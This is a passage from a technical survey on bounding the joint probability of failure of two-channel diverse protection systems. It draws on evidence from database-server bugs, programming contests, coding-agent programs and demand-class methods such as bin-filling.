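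Littlewood and Povyakalo propose taking the value from past decisions. In an industry that has built several similar systems, an assessor could calculate the largest permissible doubt for each one that regulators accepted and that has since performed well. Using the smallest of these for the new system would make its assessment at least as strict as the earlier ones. This would make the assessments consistent, but it would not show that the earlier decisions were right. A protection system that meets one or two real demands a year could have a joint pfd of 10⁻³ rather than 10⁻⁶ and still very probably go decades without a failure.

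### Challenging someone else's claim

Because the doubt is so hard to justify, Littlewood and Povyakalo think their method is most useful for challenging other people's claims. A regulator who receives a case built on cautious channel figures can use those figures and the number of tests to calculate the largest permissible doubt, then ask whether the applicant can defend a doubt that small. For the original licensing case, with 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² taken at face value, no doubt at all is permissible.

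This use avoids some of the difficulties because the regulator only has to judge whether the required value for the doubt is believable, not produce one. A requirement to be 97.6% sure that the channels are not worse than independent is easier to argue about than a general assurance that the dependence is modest. However, the channel pfds are still uncertain, and a regulator who accepts the applicant's figures for them too readily will calculate too generous a limit.

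Failing the challenge means that the beliefs stated so far do not support the claim. The system may still be adequate, and the applicant may be able to state more beliefs. The worst case is severe because it allows for the pair being very much worse than independent if it is worse at all. Many engineers would consider a joint pfd of three times the product far more likely than one of a thousand times the product.

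Salako and Muhammad's general solution allows for this, since it accepts probabilities for any number of ranges. For the pair at 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ with a 10% doubt, if the assessor is also 99% sure that the joint pfd is at most 10⁻⁶, ten times the product, the worst prior has 90% at 10⁻⁷, 9% at 10⁻⁶ and 1% higher up. Before any tests, the bound drops from 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, and the number of failure-free tests needed to claim 10⁻⁶ drops from 43,667 to about 2,000. However, both reductions depend entirely on the 99% figure, and the applicant would have to find evidence for it.

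## Measured gains from diversity in real software

A 10% doubt about dependence, or 99% confidence that the joint pfd is within ten times the product of the channfeds' pfds, is only as reliable as the evidence for it. The best evidence would be service records from many earlier pairs, built in a similar way for a similar purpose, with enough failures in each to show how strongly the channels' failures were linked. An assessor could then count the pairs whose channels failed together more often than independence predicts. Even if there were none, the assessor would need 29 pairs to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one pair in ten does worse than independence.

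In 2013 Littlewood and Povyakalo knew of no published data on dependence between the channels of real systems, although several well-known multi-channel systems had been running for years. Researchers have instead had to use bug reports for commercial products, programs submitted to competitions, and experiments.

### Bugs shared by database servers

Several suppliers offer database servers that accept nearly the same query language, SQL, so a buyer can get two diverse channels without paying to develop either. Gashi, Popov and Strigini (2007), in *Fault Tolerance via Diversity for Off-The-Shelf Products*, collected 181 bug reports for four of these servers: Interbase, PostgreSQL, Oracle and Microsoft SQL Server. For each bug, they ran the script that triggers the failure on the server it was reported for, then translated the script and ran it on the other three where possible. They counted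 a joint failure whenever the same script made two servers fail.

Seventy of the scripts used features that only one server had. Of the other 111, twelve made two servers fail, and none made more than two fail. A second study used 92 reports for later releases of PostgreSQL and of Firebird, the open-source successor to Interbase. It found five more joint failures, none in more than two servers.

A pair of database servers is not quite a 1-out-of-2 system, because when their answers differ, the software that compares them can't determine which is right unless one server has crashed or reported an error. Depending on the pair, this software could have continued with the correct answer for between 34% and 61% of the bugs. For almost all the rest, it could have detected the disagreement and stopped. It would have detected nothing in four of the twelve joint failures, because both servers gave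 the same wrong answer without an error message.

Stopping is still better than relying on ordinary backup arrangements, which depend on a faulty server crashing or reporting an error. In the first study, 44% to 66% of the bugs that caused failures, depending on the server, caused neither a crash nor an error report.

Gashi and colleagues also compared successive releases of the same product. Of 84 bugs that made Interbase 6.0 or Firebird 1.0 fail, 57 made both fail. Of 93 bugs that made either of two PostgreSQL releases fail, 35 made both fail. Each pair of one Interbase or Firebird release and one PostgreSQL release shared at most two bugs.

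A count of shared bugs gives each one the same weight, but the bugs differ greatly in how much they would matter to a user. Firebird and Microsoft's server both crash on very long arithmetic expressions, of more than 8,000 characters in one case and 2,834 in the other, which hardly anyone would write. PostgreSQL and Firebird both reject some valid updates. If a column holds the numbers 0, 1 and 2 and must not contain duplicates, adding 2 to each number briefly produces two 2s, and both servers report an error. Gashi and colleagues found that, with all the values they tried, either both servers failed or neither did, and they expected this bug to cause fairly frequent failures in applications that make many updates.

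### From a share of bugs to a joint pfd

Bishop, Gashi and colleagues (2007), in *Reliability Modeling of a 1-Out-Of-2 System*, tried to turn these counts into a reliability estimate. If a proportion β of the bugs reported for server A also make server B fail, and shared bugs cause failures as often as the others, then:

joint pfd = β · pA

The assessor takes pA from A's record in the application and β from the bug reports. The table gives the counts from the first study and the 90% upper confidence bound on β for each.

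| Servers A and B | A's bugs that also fail B | Upper bound | B's bugs that also fail A | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interbase, PostgreSQL | 1 of 28 | 13.2% | 0 of 24 | 9.2% |
| Interbase, Oracle | 0 of 31 | 7.2% | 0 of 4 | 43.6% |
| Interbase, Microsoft | 2 of 35 | 14.5% | 1 of 12 | 28.8% |
| PostgreSQL, Oracle | 0 of 30 | 7.4% | 1 of 4 | 67.9% |
| PostgreSQL, Microsoft | 2 of 33 | 15.3% | 6 of 18 | 51.1% |
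| Oracle, Microsoft | 0 of 4 | 43.6% | 0 of 12 | 17.5% |

Bishop and colleagues concluded that β is about 10% or lower for most pairs, so a second server might make failures ten times rarer. Ten of the twelve estimates fall below 10%, but only three of the upper bounds do. The tenfold gain is a reasonable guess from this data, but an assessor could not claim it with 90% confidence for most of the pairs.

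The calculation also depends on shared bugs causing failures about as often as other bugs, and the bug reports don't show whether they do. Suppose server A has a pfd of 10⁻³ and 20 known bugs, one of which also affects B, so that β is 5%. If all 20 cause failures equally often, the joint pfd is 5 × 10⁻⁵. If the shared bug causes 90% of A's failures, the joint pfd is 9 × 10⁻⁴, and adding B prevents only 10% of A's failures. If the shared bug causes one in a thousand of A's failures, the joint pfd is 10⁻⁶.

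Bishop and colleagues checked whether shared bugs are unusual. They thought that, if anything, the bugs that cause the most failures were more likely to be shared, which would make their estimate too pessimistic for the bugs that remain. Because frequent bugs tend to be found first, they compared the earlier and later halves of each set of reports. Only one set, the 18 Microsoft bugs that could run on PostgreSQL, contained more than two shared bugs. One of the first nine was shared, and five of the last nine were. This suggests more sharing among rarer bugs, the opposite of what they expected, though it could be chance.

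They accepted the assumption because at most one of their twelve comparisons rejected it at the 90% level. But six of the twelve sets contained no shared bugs, so those six could not have provided evidence against it.

Other gaps between bug counts and a joint pfd remain even if shared bugs are typical:

- Many failures never become reports. Suppliers discourage users from reporting a known bug again, and users are more likely to report a crash than a slightly wrong answer. Gashi and colleagues think the reports therefore understate the subtle failures for which diversity would help most. Nobody knows whether two servers share those more or less often than the others.
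- The reports come from all of a product's users, while a pfd applies to one installation. A company that never adds two timestamps is unaffected by a shared bug in adding them.
- A script usually tests one demand, but a bug may affect many. One shared bug makes Microsoft's server fail on every demand that defeats Firebird and on others besides. Had the script used one of those others, the bug would have looked as if only Microsoft's server had it.

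Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013) point out in *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance* that, for systems meant to keep working correctly while under attack, the benefit of diversity depends directly on how differently the components fail. A count of the vulnerabilities that two operating systems share does not show how often each would cause a failure either, and frequencies from ordinary use would not help, because an attacker chooses which vulnerability to exploit. Antivirus engines are easier to compare, because a tester can give two of them the same malicious files and count the files that both miss. But the result is a joint pfd only for a user who receives the same mix of files.

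### Thousands of programs for the same task

Unlike the bug reports, programming competitions provide a complete set of demands and the outcome of every program on each one. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (Van der Meulen, 2008) used the archive of a website that sets programming problems and checks the answers automatically. One popular problem gives a rule for producing a chain of numbers (halve an even number, triple an odd one and add one, stop at 1). The program receives two numbers and has to find the longest chain that starts between them.

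Of the 13,575 people who attempted the task, 5,506 wrote a correct program on their first attempt. Van der Meulen ran the programs on all 2,500 pairs of numbers from 1 to 50, treating every pair as equally likely. He used each person's first attempt, excluded programs that got every pair wrong, and calculated how often two programs chosen at random would fail together. Two programs failed together if both gave a wrong answer for the same pair of numbers, even if their answers differed. He then removed the worst programs step by step to see how the gain from a second program changed as the pool improved.

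When the programs in the pool were unreliable, pairs failed almost as rarely as if their failures had been independent. Once the average pfd fell below about 5 × 10⁻³, a pair failed roughly 100 times less often than a single program, however reliable the programs became. If failures had been independent, a pair would have failed 200 times less often at that point and 10,000 times less often at an average pfd of 10⁻⁴.

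A simple calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose a fraction *f* of programmers make a particular mistake, which causes failures on a fraction *r* of demands, and nobody makes any other. The average pfd is *fr*. Two programmers working separately both make the mistake with probability *f*², so the average joint pfd is *f*²*r*. Therefore:

- a pair fails 1/*f* times less often than a single program
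- the joint pfd is 1/*r* times the value that independence would give.

The most common mistake in the competition was to assume that the first number would never be larger than the second. About a third of the first attempts that van der Meulen classified contained it. It causes failures on 49% of the demands, so the joint pfd is only about twice the product of the individual pfds (the ratio is 1/*r*), and the result looks close to independence. For a mistake that affects one demand in a thousand, the joint pfd is a thousand times the product. The gain over a single program is still 1/*f*, because it depends on how many programmers make the mistake, not on how often the mistake causes failures.

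This helps answer whether a pair's ratio to independence or its gain over a single program carries over to more reliable software, which Popov and colleagues left open. In the competition, neither held throughout. Pairs of unreliable programs failed together at close to the product of their individual failure probabilities, while pairs of reliable ones kept a roughly constant gain over a single program. On this evidence, an assessor of two very reliable channels should expect the ratio to the product to be large. But van der Meulen improved the pool by discarding bad programs, whereas a better development process might also make each mistake less common, which would increase the gain.

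Few pairs come near the average gain of 100. In the simple calculation with *f* at 1%, one pair in 10,000 has the mistake in both channels and gets no benefit from the second, while the rest never fail.

In *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, van der Meulen and Revilla (2008) extended the analysis to 89,402 programs written for 60 problems and confirmed most of these findings. They also found that using two programming languages helped only a little. In the number-chain problem, Pascal programmers almost never made mistakes in a standard counting loop, while C programmers made many different ones. But most of the faults came from misreading the problem, which changing the language does little to prevent.

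These were small programs that individuals wrote without any of the reviews and testing that safety software goes through. The method also cannot measure a non-zero pfd below 4 × 10⁻⁴, which corresponds to one failure in the 2,500 demands. The results are therefore better evidence for how the gain changes with reliability than for how large the gain would be in a protection system.

### A doubt of 14% from Knight and Leveson's programs

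Only one published figure directly addresses the doubt in Littlewood and Povyakalo's bound. For each of the 162 pairs in Knight and Leveson's experiment with one program from each university, they tested the hypothesis that the pair was no worse than independent. They rejected it for 23 pairs, which gives a doubt of 23/162, or 14.2%. This is below the 23% they could allow in their preferred example. They cautioned that the programs were not comparable to a real protection system, either in the problem they solved or in how they were developed.

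Failing to reject independence may also just mean that there was too little data, because a test rejects a hypothesis only when the data would be very surprising if it were true. Suppose two programs each fail on ten of a million tests. If their failures are independent, the joint pfd is about 10⁻¹⁰. Even if the joint pfd is really 10⁻⁷, a thousand times higher, there is a 90% chance that a million tests will show no joint failure. The pair would then count among the 139, just as it would if its failures were independent. Popov and colleagues make this point about the more reliable programs in the experiment.

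This way of estimating doubt can make it look smaller when fewer tests are run. If Knight and Leveson had run only ten tests, almost no pair would have been rejected, and the estimated doubt would have been close to zero.

Popov and colleagues' breakdown of the 162 pairs shows how much the result depends on how the pairs are counted. In 36 pairs, the programs failed together more often than they would if their failures were independent. In 54, both programs failed on some tests but never on the same one. The other 72 count as independent only because at least one program in each pair never failed, so they provide no information about how failures coincide.

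| Pairs counted as worse than independent | Out of | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 23 rejected by the test | all 162 | 14% |
| 36 with more joint failures than independence predicts | all 162 | 22% |
| 23 rejected by the test | the 90 in which both programs failed | 26% |
| 36 with more joint failures than independence predicts | the 90 in which both programs failed | 40% |

An assessor whose case can tolerate a doubt of 23% would accept the first two figures and reject the others. One argument for counting all 162 pairs is that a program that passes a million tests makes a good channel however the other one performs. This is evidence that the joint pfd is low, but not that the channels fail independently. The 162 pairs also came from only 27 programs, so they are far from 162 separate observations.

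### A gain that needs no belief about joint failures

The same data illustrate a more modest claim that an assessor can make without knowing how the channels' failures are related. Popov and colleagues point out that a pair's pfd can exceed a required limit only if both channels' pfds exceed it. If two separate projects each have a 10% chance of producing a channel with a pfd above 10⁻⁴, the pair has at most a 1% chance of exceeding that limit.

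This calculation multiplies the probabilities of two projects' outcomes, not the probabilities of two channels failing on the same demand. It still assumes that the projects' outcomes are independent, which would be wrong if both worked from the same faulty requirements. It only increases confidence in the 10⁻⁴ figure and does not support a lower one.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, six of the nine programs from one university failed at least once, as did 15 of the 18 from the other. Multiplying these proportions shows that at most 56% of the pairs with one program from each university could have failed together in the tests. In fact, 22% did.

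The gain also depends on how many demands the system must handle. On average, the pairs were 64 times less likely than single programs to fail on one demand, 50 times less likely to fail at least once in 100 demands, and 10 times less likely to do so in 10,000. Over an unlimited number of demands, the advantage shrinks to 3.5 times, because any pair with a shared fault eventually meets a demand that triggers it. For a channel that must never fail in the life of a plant, the proportion of pairs with no shared fault matters more than the average pfd.

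### Programs written by AI agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in 2026 with coding agents, AI systems that write and test programs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, they gave the original missile-interceptor specification to agents from five companies and obtained 69 programs, 23 each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of these, 21 failed the acceptance test, and the agents had no chance to correct them. The researchers ran a million random inputs and counted those on which at least two programs in the same language failed. Shape of Code's *Impact of input distribution on faults experienced* (2026) and an earlier article on the same site analyse the experiment's data.

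| Language | Expected if failures were independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| Python | 57 | 424 |
| Rust | 6 | 424 |

For Pascal and Rust, the observed number is about 70 times the expected one, compared with about ten times for the students in 1986. Even so, the agents' programs had fewer inputs with multiple failures than the students' programs, and Shape of Code notes that the agents' error rates look much lower. The larger ratio fits van der Meulen's results, since more reliable programs tend to be further from independence.

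The three observed numbers are almost identical. All the programs received the same inputs, so a likely explanation is that programs in all three languages contained the same mistake, probably from how the agents read the specification. If so, writing the second channel in a different language would not have avoided the mistake.

These counts limit the observed joint pfd of any two programs in the same language to about 4 × 10⁻⁴, but they don't show how the joint failures are spread over pairs. All 424 inputs could come from a mistake shared by only two programs, in which case no other pair would fail together, or from a mistake shared by most of the programs. An assessor would also want to know whether agents from different companies share fewer mistakes than agents from the same company, which requires a count for each pair.

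The data also provide a rare measurement of how much the operational profile affects reliability. The original tests spread the radar points evenly over a square. Shape of Code changed the random generator to cluster the points more and reran four of the programs. The failure rates of three programs rose, by up to 3.9 times, while that of the Python program fell. Changing only the random seed changed the failure rates by 10% to 20%. The programs themselves were unchanged, so a bug count would have been the same in every run.

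### What operators would have to record

The missing quantity is the proportion of one channel's failures, not bugs, that the other shares. A supplier could estimate how much each bug matters by recording the amount of use and every failure, including repeats from known bugs. Bishop and colleagues describe a second model that uses the times between failures, but could not apply it because they had no data on use. Suppliers of licensed products may know how many copies are installed. For open-source products, downloads are a poor substitute because people may download a server and never use it, or get it as part of an operating system.

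A buyer can collect better data by sending a copy of every query to a second server and logging each disagreement. A rough estimate doesn't need much data. If server A fails 29 times and server B gives the right answer every time, the buyer can be 95% confident that B shares fewer than one in ten of A's failures in that application. Supporting a hundredfold gain with the same confidence takes 299 failures of A, again with B right every time.

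A log of disagreements misses the worst joint failures, in which both servers give the same wrong answer. The operator must also check some of the answers on which they agree. Checking a random sample is slow, because about 30,000 answers would all have to be correct to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 is wrong. Replaying the queries on a third server would be quicker, and none of the 273 bug scripts made three different products fail, but this method would still miss any mistake that all three servers share.

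In a protection system, single-channel failures are easier to overlook than joint failures, in which the plant stays outside its safe limits and nothing trips. Littlewood and Povyakalo call single-channel failures "vote-outs" and knew of no system whose operators routinely logged them. They expected that even with such records, an assessor would have trouble applying them to a new system, which may differ from earlier ones in ways that affect how its channels fail.

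## Using what is known about different kinds of demand

An assessor may know more about a system than one pfd per channel, even when other systems offer little guidance on how dependent the channels' failures are. Some accidents require more of the protection equipment to work than others do, and a channel's records may show which kinds of demand it handles badly. *Estimating Bounds on the Reliability of Diverse Systems* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2003) uses such details to bound the joint pfd of a particular pair of channels.

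### Taking the better channel for each kind of demand

The assessor sorts the demands into groups and finds each channel's pfd within each group. In any group, the pair fails no more often than the channel that is better there. Averaging these smaller pfds over the groups gives:

joint pfd ≤ Σ *f*(*i*) · min(pA(*i*), pB(*i*))

Here *f*(*i*) is the probability that a demand belongs to group *i*, pA(*i*) and pB(*i*) are the channel pfds within that group, and Σ means the sum over all groups.

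Suppose two channels each have an overall pfd of 10⁻³, and half of all demands are pipe breaks and half are power failures.

| Kind of demand | Share | Channel A | Channel B | Smaller pfd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe breaks | 50% | 0.0019 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Power failures | 50% | 0.0001 | 0.0019 | 0.0001 |
| All demands | 100% | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

The bound is 10⁻⁴, a tenth of the bound given by the overall figures, and it needs no assumption about how the failures coincide. It is lower because each channel is the more reliable one in a different group of demands. If A were the better channel in both groups, the bound would be A's overall pfd.

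For comparison, Littlewood and colleagues also calculate an optimistic figure by assuming that the channels fail independently within each group. For the table this is 0.0019 × 0.0001, or 1.9 × 10⁻⁷. They expect failures within a group to be positively correlated, so an assessor should not claim a pfd lower than this. The optimistic and conservative figures are close only if one channel nearly always fails in the groups that matter most, because both figures are then close to the other channel's pfd. Sizewell B is an extreme case, since its secondary system does not cover the rarest demands. Those demands can be included in the calculation by giving the secondary a pfd of 1 for them, which makes the joint pfd for them equal to the primary's.

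Littlewood and colleagues report that, with data from a 1991 experiment, the safe bound was lower than the product of the two overall pfds for some operational profiles. For those profiles, the detailed figures supported a stronger claim than the discredited assumption of independence would have. A similar result is unlikely for protection channels. If each channel had an overall pfd of 10⁻³, the smaller of the two pfds for each kind of demand would have to average less than 10⁻⁶, which feasible testing cannot demonstrate.

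Splitting the demands more finely never raises the bound on the joint pfd if the pfds are exact. If every group were a single demand, and each program always failed or always succeeded on it, the bound would equal the joint pfd. But finer splitting leaves less evidence about each group. A channel that passes 10,000 tests has a 99% confidence bound of 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ on its pfd. If those tests are divided equally among ten groups, the bound for each group is 4.6 × 10⁻³, and the assessor can be only 90% sure that all ten bounds hold.

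The method therefore adds little for channels that have never failed in testing. It is more useful for bought-in products with a long service history, because they have failed often enough to show which kinds of demand they handle badly.

### When the pfds can be multiplied within a class

An assessor can make a stronger reliability claim if one channel is simple hardware. A *demand class* is a group of demands treated alike because at least one channel has the same pfd on all of them. For simple hardware, this usually means every demand in the class needs the same equipment to work.

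*A conservative bound for the probability of failure* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2014) explains when the channel pfds can be multiplied within such a class. On any particular demand, the failure of one channel must have no effect on whether the other fails. If channel B also has the same pfd, *b*, on every demand in the class, the chance that both channels fail on demand *x* is *b* times A's chance of failing on *x*. Averaging over the class gives *b* times A's pfd in that class. This holds however unevenly A's failures are spread over the class, because B is no more likely to fail on the demands where A fails.

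An earthquake that damages both channels would break this rule if it were mixed in with ordinary demands. Bishop and colleagues put such events in a separate class, with a pfd close to 1 for both channels. If one demand in 10,000 came with an earthquake strong enough to disable both channels, that class would add 10⁻⁴ to the joint pfd.

Multiplying the channels' pfds within a class is not safe for two software channels, because each may fail on some demands in the class and succeed on others. It is also unsafe for complicated hard-wired logic that may contain design faults. In those cases, the assessor has to use the smaller pfd in each class instead. If the only worry is that a hardware channel's pfd varies somewhat within a class, the assessor can use its highest value in that class. Bishop and colleagues warned in their 2004 version of the method that ignoring such variation makes the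 result too optimistic.

The reactor that prompted this work needed fewer than 20 classes of demand. Its safety case already contained a hardware pfd for each class, because engineers routinely work out which combinations of broken parts would stop a channel from acting.

### Bin-filling

The software in that reactor had only an overall pfd. Nobody knew how its failures were spread over the classes, so Bishop and colleagues calculated the worst possible spread. Let channel A contain hardware and software, and channel B only hardware. In class *i*, the hardware pfds are hA(*i*) and hB(*i*), and the software pfd is *s*(*i*). A's total pfd is highest if its hardware and software never fail on the same demand, which gives:

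joint pfd ≤ Σ *f*(*i*) · [hA(*i*) + *s*(*i*)] · hB(*i*)

The worst spread puts as many software failures as possible where B is weakest. The assessor starts with the class in which B has its highest pfd and assigns software failures to it until A fails on every demand there. The assessor then does the same for B's next-weakest class, and so on until the software's overall pfd has been used up. Bishop and colleagues call this *bin-filling*. No other spread gives a higher result, because moving a software failure to a class where B is stronger makes a joint failure less likely.

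Their example has six classes and a software pfd of 0.001.

| Class | Share of demands | B's hardware pfd | A's hardware pfd | Worst-case software pfd | Added to joint pfd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.009 | 0.006 | 0.994 | 0.090 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 | 0.009% | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.720 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.09% | 0.007 | 0.0004 | 0.9996 | 6.300 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 4 | 0.9% | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.0001 | 0.167 × 10⁻⁶ |
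| 5 | 9% | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0 | 0.009 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 6 | 90% | 0.0004 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.036 × 10⁻⁶ |

Filling classes 1 to 3 uses up nearly all of the 0.001, and the rest goes to class 4. The resulting bound is 7.32 × 10⁻⁶. If the assessor had assumed a software pfd of 0.001 in every class, the result would have been 6.80 × 10⁻⁷, which is about eleven times lower and possibly too optimistic. An assessor who knew only the overall channel pfds could claim a pfd no lower than channel B's, about 4.7 × 10⁻⁴, which is 64 times the bin-filling bound.

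The improvement depends on assuming that the software and B fail independently within each class, so that their failure probabilities can be multiplied. Even in the worst case, where the software fails on every demand in class 3, B still handles 99.3% of them. Without that assumption, the software's failures might include every demand on which B fails. The software pfd of 0.001 is large enough for that in this example, so the bound would return to 4.7 × 10⁻⁴ even with the information about classes.

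Software could fail on every demand in a rare class, because one mistake in the code for a rare accident could make the channel fail whenever that accident happens. But Bishop and colleagues do not suggest that real software always fails in three rare classes and never fails in the two most common.

Not knowing the software's pfd in each class makes the worst-case estimate more pessimistic by an amount that depends on how much the hardware channel's pfd varies between classes. In another example, the hardware channel, B, has a pfd of 0.009 in two classes and 0.005 in the other two. The worst-case system pfd is 2.88 × 10⁻⁵, only 16% above the 2.48 × 10⁻⁵ obtained by assuming a uniform software pfd. If B's pfd were the same in every class, the two results would be identical.

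### Testing the software where the hardware is weakest

Bishop and colleagues note that estimates of the software pfd in each class could lower the bound much further. In their six-class example, extra testing would help most in classes 1 to 4, which make up only 1% of demands and so get very little testing when tests follow the operational profile. Another 459 tests of the software in each of these four classes, without a failure, would support a software pfd of at most 0.01 in each class, at 99% confidence.

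In the worst case, only a tenth of the software's failures can now fall in these classes. The rest move to class 5, where B is twelve times more reliable than in class 4. With fewer than 2,000 extra tests, the bound drops from 7.32 × 10⁻⁶ to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. The assessor can be at least 96% confident that all four limits hold, and if one of them is wrong, the original bound still applies.

Testing class 3 alone would reduce the bound much less, to 6.4 × 10⁻⁶, although class 3 accounts for 86% of the original bound. In the new worst case, most of the failures would be in class 4, where B is almost as weak.

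Uncertainty about the software's overall pfd is less of a problem here than when multiplying two uncertain pfds. If the hardware pfds are well established, the assessor can use the mean software pfd and still get a safe upper bound on the mean joint pfd. As the software pfd increases, the extra failures go to classes where B is stronger, so the bound rises more and more slowly. Its average over the possible software pfds is therefore no higher than the bound calculated from their mean.

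Errors in the shares of demands matter more, because the software's overall pfd applies only to the profile that the assessor used to estimate it. If class 3 were ten times as common as expected, software with the worst-case pattern would have a joint pfd of 6.4 × 10⁻⁵, nearly nine times the bound. Bishop and Povyakalo found the same weakness in test campaigns that neglect a rare class.

### Bounds from the hardest and easiest demands

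Before the software is written, there are no class pfds to use. Bishop and Strigini therefore return to Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty function θ(*x*), and assume that the assessor knows only its highest value, its lowest value or the ratio between them. For two teams working separately under the same development process, this gives a bound on the average joint pfd over all the pairs they might produce, not on the joint pfd of a particular pair.

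Let *m* be the average pfd of a single program, and let θ(hi) and θ(lo) be the highest and lowest difficulties. Every θ(*x*) lies between them, so [θ(*x*) − θ(lo)] · [θ(hi) − θ(*x*)] is never negative. Multiplying this out and averaging over the operational profile gives:

average joint pfd ≤ [θ(hi) + θ(lo)] · *m* − θ(hi) · θ(lo)

The average joint pfd reaches this limit if the plant meets only the hardest and the easiest demands. An assessor who doesn't know the lowest difficulty can set it to zero, which leaves the simpler limit given earlier, θ(hi) · *m*.

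Popov and Strigini derived an early form of this bound from a model of how faults arise. It uses the probability of the most likely fault instead of the highest difficulty. If that fault appears in one program in a hundred, an average pair fails at most a hundredth as often as an average program, provided no two possible faults can affect the same demand.

The assessor may instead know only the ratio *k* = θ(hi)/θ(lo). The lowest difficulty that makes the bound largest is (*k* + 1)*m*/2*k*, and substituting it gives:

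average joint pfd ≤ [(*k* + 1)²/4*k*] · *m*²

This holds if the corresponding highest difficulty, (*k* + 1)*m*/2, is at most 1. Independence on average would give *m*², so the expression in brackets is the largest factor by which the average joint pfd can exceed *m*². The factor is 1 if all demands are equally difficult, about 26 if *k* is 100, and about 250 if *k* is 1,000.

Bishop and Strigini apply the formula to programming-contest data from *An Empirical Exploration of the Difficulty Function* (Bentley, Bishop and van der Meulen, 2004). The data are first attempts by about 3,000 people at a simple mathematical problem. Of these programs, 22.8% failed on the hardest demand and 10.1% on the easiest, so *k* is 2.25 and the factor is 1.17. Whatever the operational profile, the average probability that both programs in a pair fail is at most 17% higher than it would be if they failed independently.

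The result is this good because the programs were so unreliable. A tenth of them failed on even the easiest demand, which left little room for difficulty to vary. Good programs may almost never fail on easy demands but still fail more often on a few hard ones, and *k* could then be enormous. Bishop and Strigini point out that a useful bound from *k* requires evidence that the easiest demand is difficult enough.

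### Estimating difficulty from faults in logic controllers

Bishop and Strigini estimated difficulties for industrial software using a survey of programmable logic controllers conducted for the UK Health and Safety Executive. These controllers are small industrial computers that engineers program by connecting logic elements. The survey recorded the size, failures and years of use of 125 controllers, mostly in the nuclear industry. Bishop and Strigini removed apparent duplicates, which left 96 programs.

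They treated each recorded failure as a separate fault and found that the number of faults rose roughly in proportion to program size. The average was 3 faults per 10,000 inputs and outputs, or 5 per 10,000 "coils", which are elements that imitate electrical relays.

Multiplying the number of inputs and outputs involved in a demand by the fault density gives an estimate of the demand's difficulty. This assumes that a fault in the relevant logic causes a failure on every demand that uses that logic, which Bishop and Strigini call a strong assumption. The survey could also have missed faults that had not yet caused a failure, since the controllers had been in use for an average of only 5.9 years. It did not distinguish programming faults from mistakes in the requirements, which both channels could share.

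They apply the method to a real shutdown system whose operators asked to remain anonymous. Channel A has four subsystems with 126 inputs and outputs in total, and channel B has three subsystems with 60. For illustration, they assume that the easiest demand uses only the smallest subsystem in each channel and the hardest uses all of them.

| Channel | Inputs and outputs used | Lowest difficulty | Highest difficulty | Ratio *k* |
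|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22 to 126 | 0.0066 | 0.0378 | 5.7 |
| B | 15 to 60 | 0.0045 | 0.018 | 4 |

They use A's values for both channels, as the worse case, and assume an average pfd of 0.01 for each. The highest difficulty alone gives a bound of 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ on the average joint pfd. The paper gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ for the bound that uses both difficulties and 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ for the one that uses their ratio, but these figures don't follow from the stated inputs:

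- (0.0378 + 0.0066) × 0.01 − 0.0378 × 0.0066 = 1.95 × 10⁻⁴
- (6.7² / 22.8) × 0.01² = 1.97 × 10⁻⁴.

Both bounds should therefore be about 2.0 × 10⁻⁴. The printed figures result from combining A's highest difficulty with B's lowest, which makes *k* equal to 8.4. That choice is more cautious than the one the paper describes.

Using A's values for both channels is cautious. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average joint pfd cannot exceed the square root of the product of the two channels' separate bounds. B's values give a bound of 1.44 × 10⁻⁴, so the bound for the pair is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴. The inequality also holds for channels with different difficulty functions, a case Bishop and Strigini left for later work.

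There is a more serious problem if the channels are as reliable as protection systems usually need to be. If the lowest difficulty is 0.0066, the average pfd cannot be 10⁻³, because an average cannot be below the smallest value. The estimated difficulties must then be too high, probably because most faults cause failures on only a few of the demands that use the faulty logic. An assessor could keep the ratio of 5.7 and claim an average joint pfd of about 2 × 10⁻⁶, but this claim would depend entirely on difficulty being proportional to the amount of logic. The controller data are too sparse to establish that for small programs, and there were no data for more critical systems.

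Bishop and Strigini call their methods for estimating the parameters "very preliminary" and say the methods need much more evidence before anyone uses them for prediction. They see better prospects for random hardware failures, where engineers can more easily estimate how the failure rate changes with heat or other stress.

If the process fairly describes how the pair being assessed was produced, the average joint pfd is the probability, before any test results are seen, that this pair fails on its next demand. The average alone guarantees only that at most 1% of pairs have a joint pfd more than 100 times the average. In the shutdown example, this gives a 99% confidence bound of 0.02, twice the average pfd of a single channel.

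## Relying on a second channel simple enough to be free of faults

The bounds so far all allow for failures of both channels. An assessor can argue differently if one channel is very simple, like the secondary system at Sizewell B. Such a channel may contain no design faults, in which case it can't share any with the other channel. Nobody could be certain that it has none, but an assessor may be able to give a probability that it doesn't. Littlewood and Rushby worked out how to use that probability in a reliability claim for the whole system.

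A channel simple enough that it may be free of faults is called *possibly perfect*. "Perfect" means that no design fault will make the channel fail dangerously, however many demands it meets. A perfect channel may still violate a requirement that doesn't affect safety. Its hardware can also break down, and the assessor has to allow for that separately. The *probability of non-perfection*, or pnp, is the chance that the channel contains a fault that can make it fail.

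### Why these two probabilities can be multiplied

Let A be a complex channel with a pfd of pA, and B a possibly perfect channel with a pnp of pnpB. A demand drawn at random then leads to one of four cases.

| Channel A on this demand | Channel B | Can the system fail? |
|---|---|---|
| acts | perfect | no |
| acts | imperfect | no |
| fails | perfect | no |
| fails | imperfect | yes |

The proof has three steps:

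1. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Its probability of failure is therefore the probability of that combination, multiplied by the chance that B then fails on the same demand.
2. Nobody knows that last chance, so Littlewood and Rushby set it to 1. They assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.
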